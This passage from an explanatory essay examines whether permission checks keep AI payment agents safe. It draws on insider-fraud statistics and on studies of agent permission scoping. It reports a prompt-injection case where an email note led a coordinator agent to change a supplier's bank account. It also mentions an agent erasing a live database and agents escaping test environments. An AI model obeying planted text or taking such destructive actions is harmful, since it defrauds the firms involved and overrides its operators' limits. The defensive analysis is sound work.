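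CERT's percentages cover deliberate acts, but agents can do harm without any motive, as when Replit's agent erased a live database. Agents' mistakes usually involve access they already hold, so including accidents would probably raise the share of harm that involves permitted access. Including agents that broke out of test environments would lower it. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

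The figures on human insiders also reflect careers and grievances. Most saboteurs lacked authorized access because they had lost their jobs, whereas a company need not worry that a retired agent will return for revenge. Without careers, agents also lack some of the warning signs that employers can look for in people, such as a recent resignation. Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) describes similar warning signs for fraud, based on ACFE's latest survey. Coworkers supplied many of the tips that exposed those frauds, and an accounts office staffed mostly by agents would have few coworkers to notice such signs.

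CERT's 75% figure for fraud therefore doesn't predict how agents will behave. But a permission check can't determine the purpose of a request, whether it comes from a clerk, an agent, or an agent following an outsider's instructions. This limitation doesn't depend on statistics about insiders, but we also can't infer from it how many harmful requests look exactly like legitimate ones.

### A false invoice

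Suppose a company lets an agent pay vendors on an approved list, up to $10,000 per invoice. The list includes each vendor's bank account, and the agent can't edit the list. An $8,400 invoice arrives in an approved vendor's name for machine parts that nobody ordered.

The permission check lets the payment through because the agent is allowed to pay this vendor this amount. The check would still have stopped an invoice from a company that wasn't on the list, and it restricts payment to the account on file, so an outsider impersonating the vendor would get nothing. The invoice's sender can profit only if they are the vendor or someone changes the account.

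*NOMOS* (2026) describes a way to turn written policies into checks on an agent's actions, and it reports a similar result. In simulated banking tasks, the checks cut the measured success rate of attacks from about 45% to zero. But planted instructions still diverted some payments to payees the user already had, which the test did not count as successful attacks.

The next control, invoice matching, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Neither exists, so the control stops the payment. Matching works here because it uses separate evidence about whether the company owes the money. It would fail if a dishonest employee had entered a false order and delivery record, as the city employee with the invented vendor did.

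A second approval helps only if the approver checks something new. An approver who reads a false invoice and recognizes the vendor's name will probably approve it, while one who calls the department that supposedly ordered the parts will not. If the approver is another copy of the same model reading the same documents, it may add very little. Suppose two reviewers each miss one false invoice in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 100, but if they always make the same mistakes, one in ten will still get through.

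An audit can find a false invoice by comparing payments with the goods received, but by then the money has gone. In ACFE's survey, a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. One false invoice of $8,400 a month would cost about $100,000 in that time. An agent could pay the same 12 invoices in a few minutes, so a yearly audit protects a company less well against an agent than against a clerk.

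Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* gives some evidence from ACFE's survey that reviews and audits reduce losses from human fraud. Median losses were 55% lower in organizations with management review and 50% lower in those with surprise audits. Some of that difference may be because organizations that carry out audits are better run in other ways.

The table applies the four controls to this invoice and three variations on it.

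| Type of false payment | Permission check | Invoice matching | Second approval | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor not on the approved list | Stops it | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Approved vendor, but nobody ordered anything | Allows it | Stops it | Stops it if the approver asks who ordered the parts | Finds it |
| Genuine invoice, but someone has changed the vendor's account on the list | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it if the approver calls the vendor on a known number | Finds it, often after the vendor complains |
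| Approved vendor, with a false order and delivery record | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it if the approver looks for the goods | Finds it if the auditor looks for the goods |

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested a changed-account attack on a team of five agents that handled a small firm's bills. One agent read the suppliers' emails, another checked invoices against orders and deliveries, a third approved payments and a fourth made them. The fifth coordinated the others and could change the bank's list of payees. No agent could both approve a payment and make it.

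The attack was an email with a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs, the agents passed the note along until it reached the coordinator, and in seven of those runs the coordinator changed the account. The firm lost no money during the test, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account, but its next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new one.

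The agents' permissions allowed every step. Separation of duties did not prevent the change, because the coordinator could edit the payee list alone and the attacker's instruction reached it as ordinary text. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. This fix worked by limiting what the agents read, so it would not suit a task such as summarizing customers' complaints, where the agent needs the full text.

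### Permissions for a single task

A defender of permission checks could reply that the agents in these examples had too much access. Companies usually give employees permissions for a whole role because changing them for every task would take too much time. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that setting permissions for each task is practical for agents because their tasks arrive as text, which software can read to choose the permissions in a fraction of a second. The permissions can also expire when the task ends, which prevents the kind of forgotten access that many saboteurs used after losing their jobs.

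Noyan tested permission limits on office tasks for an invented company, with 15 permissions weighted by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 28% of the risk-weighted access it would have had with all 15. Adding limits for each task raised the reduction to 84%. These figures include permissions the agent needed, so the error rates matter just as much.

In Noyan's main comparison, a small language model trained for the job gave too much access on 23% of the 100 test tasks and too little on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, gave too much on 42% and too little on 11%. Too much access leaves an opening for an attacker, while too little makes the task fail or means someone has to be asked for more. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for a usable system: it should withhold a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks, and it should be precise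 in what it grants. No version met both. All the tasks were harmless, so the results don't show how often an attacker could trick the model into granting more.

Other researchers have tested narrow permissions under attack. The tests in the table all use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a simulated task, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instruction in the material the agent reads. They use different parts of the benchmark, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

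| Test | Who or what sets the permissions | Attack success without and with them | Change in tasks completed when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | A language model | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little or none |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | People, in advance | 45.6% and 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | People, in advance | 33.2% and 0% | Down 7.2 points |
| seL4, GPT-4o mini | The benchmark's own solution to each task | 48% and 7% | Down 10 points, possibly by chance |

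In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules from the user's request, before the agent had read anything an attacker could have planted. The model then proposed revisions as the agent learned more. A separate program checked whether each revision would add access, and the 6% that would do so needed approval. The 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which the researchers approved every addition automatically. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

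In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) wrote the rules by hand for each type of application. Their system issues a new permission for each action. In banking, the permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The system also refuses a payment if the recipient's details come only from untrusted text. This rule goes beyond an ordinary permission check because it tests where the details came from.

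The two teams' results differ on how much model-written rules interfere with ordinary work. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with the rules as without them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran Progent and found that, when there was no attack, its agents completed 68% of tasks, compared with 78% for their own system. They found that Progent's rules often blocked legitimate actions whose details the model had not foreseen. The size of the gap is uncertain because they ran each test only once and compared a rival system with their own.

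People also make mistakes when they write rules. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap used details that its rules had left unprotected. Muruaga's system, which also needs people to set up rules for each type of application, lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve exceptional requests, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

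In Alhindi's test, every attack that still succeeded used only functions that the user's task required. About half of them sent money to the attacker using the function that the agent needed to pay a bill. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that attempted every step of each attack, to find out what a fully compromised agent could do. Task-specific permissions stopped 181 of 248 attacks. The other 67, or 27%, needed only access that the task required. Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's solutions, so rules written without knowing the solutions would probably stop fewer attacks.

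Those numbers show how many attacks depended on access the work did not require, which the studies of human fraud do not measure. Narrow permissions are worth having if they can stop nearly three-quarters of attacks by a compromised agent, but they are not a complete safeguard. Shi and colleagues, who built Progent, state that it cannot stop attacks that stay within the access a task needs. In Muruaga's tests, 14 of the 18 attacks that got through used the same type of action as the real task.

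Narrowing the agent's permission enough to block the false invoice eventually requires checking the invoice against a purchase order, which is more than a permission check. The company could replace the agent's general right to pay vendors with permission to pay one vendor $8,400, once, within the next minute. But whoever or whatever writes that permission has to get the vendor and the amount from somewhere. If they come from the invoice, the agent has permission to pay the false invoice and pays it. If they come from the purchase order, the agent gets no permission because no order exists, but looking for that order is already invoice matching.
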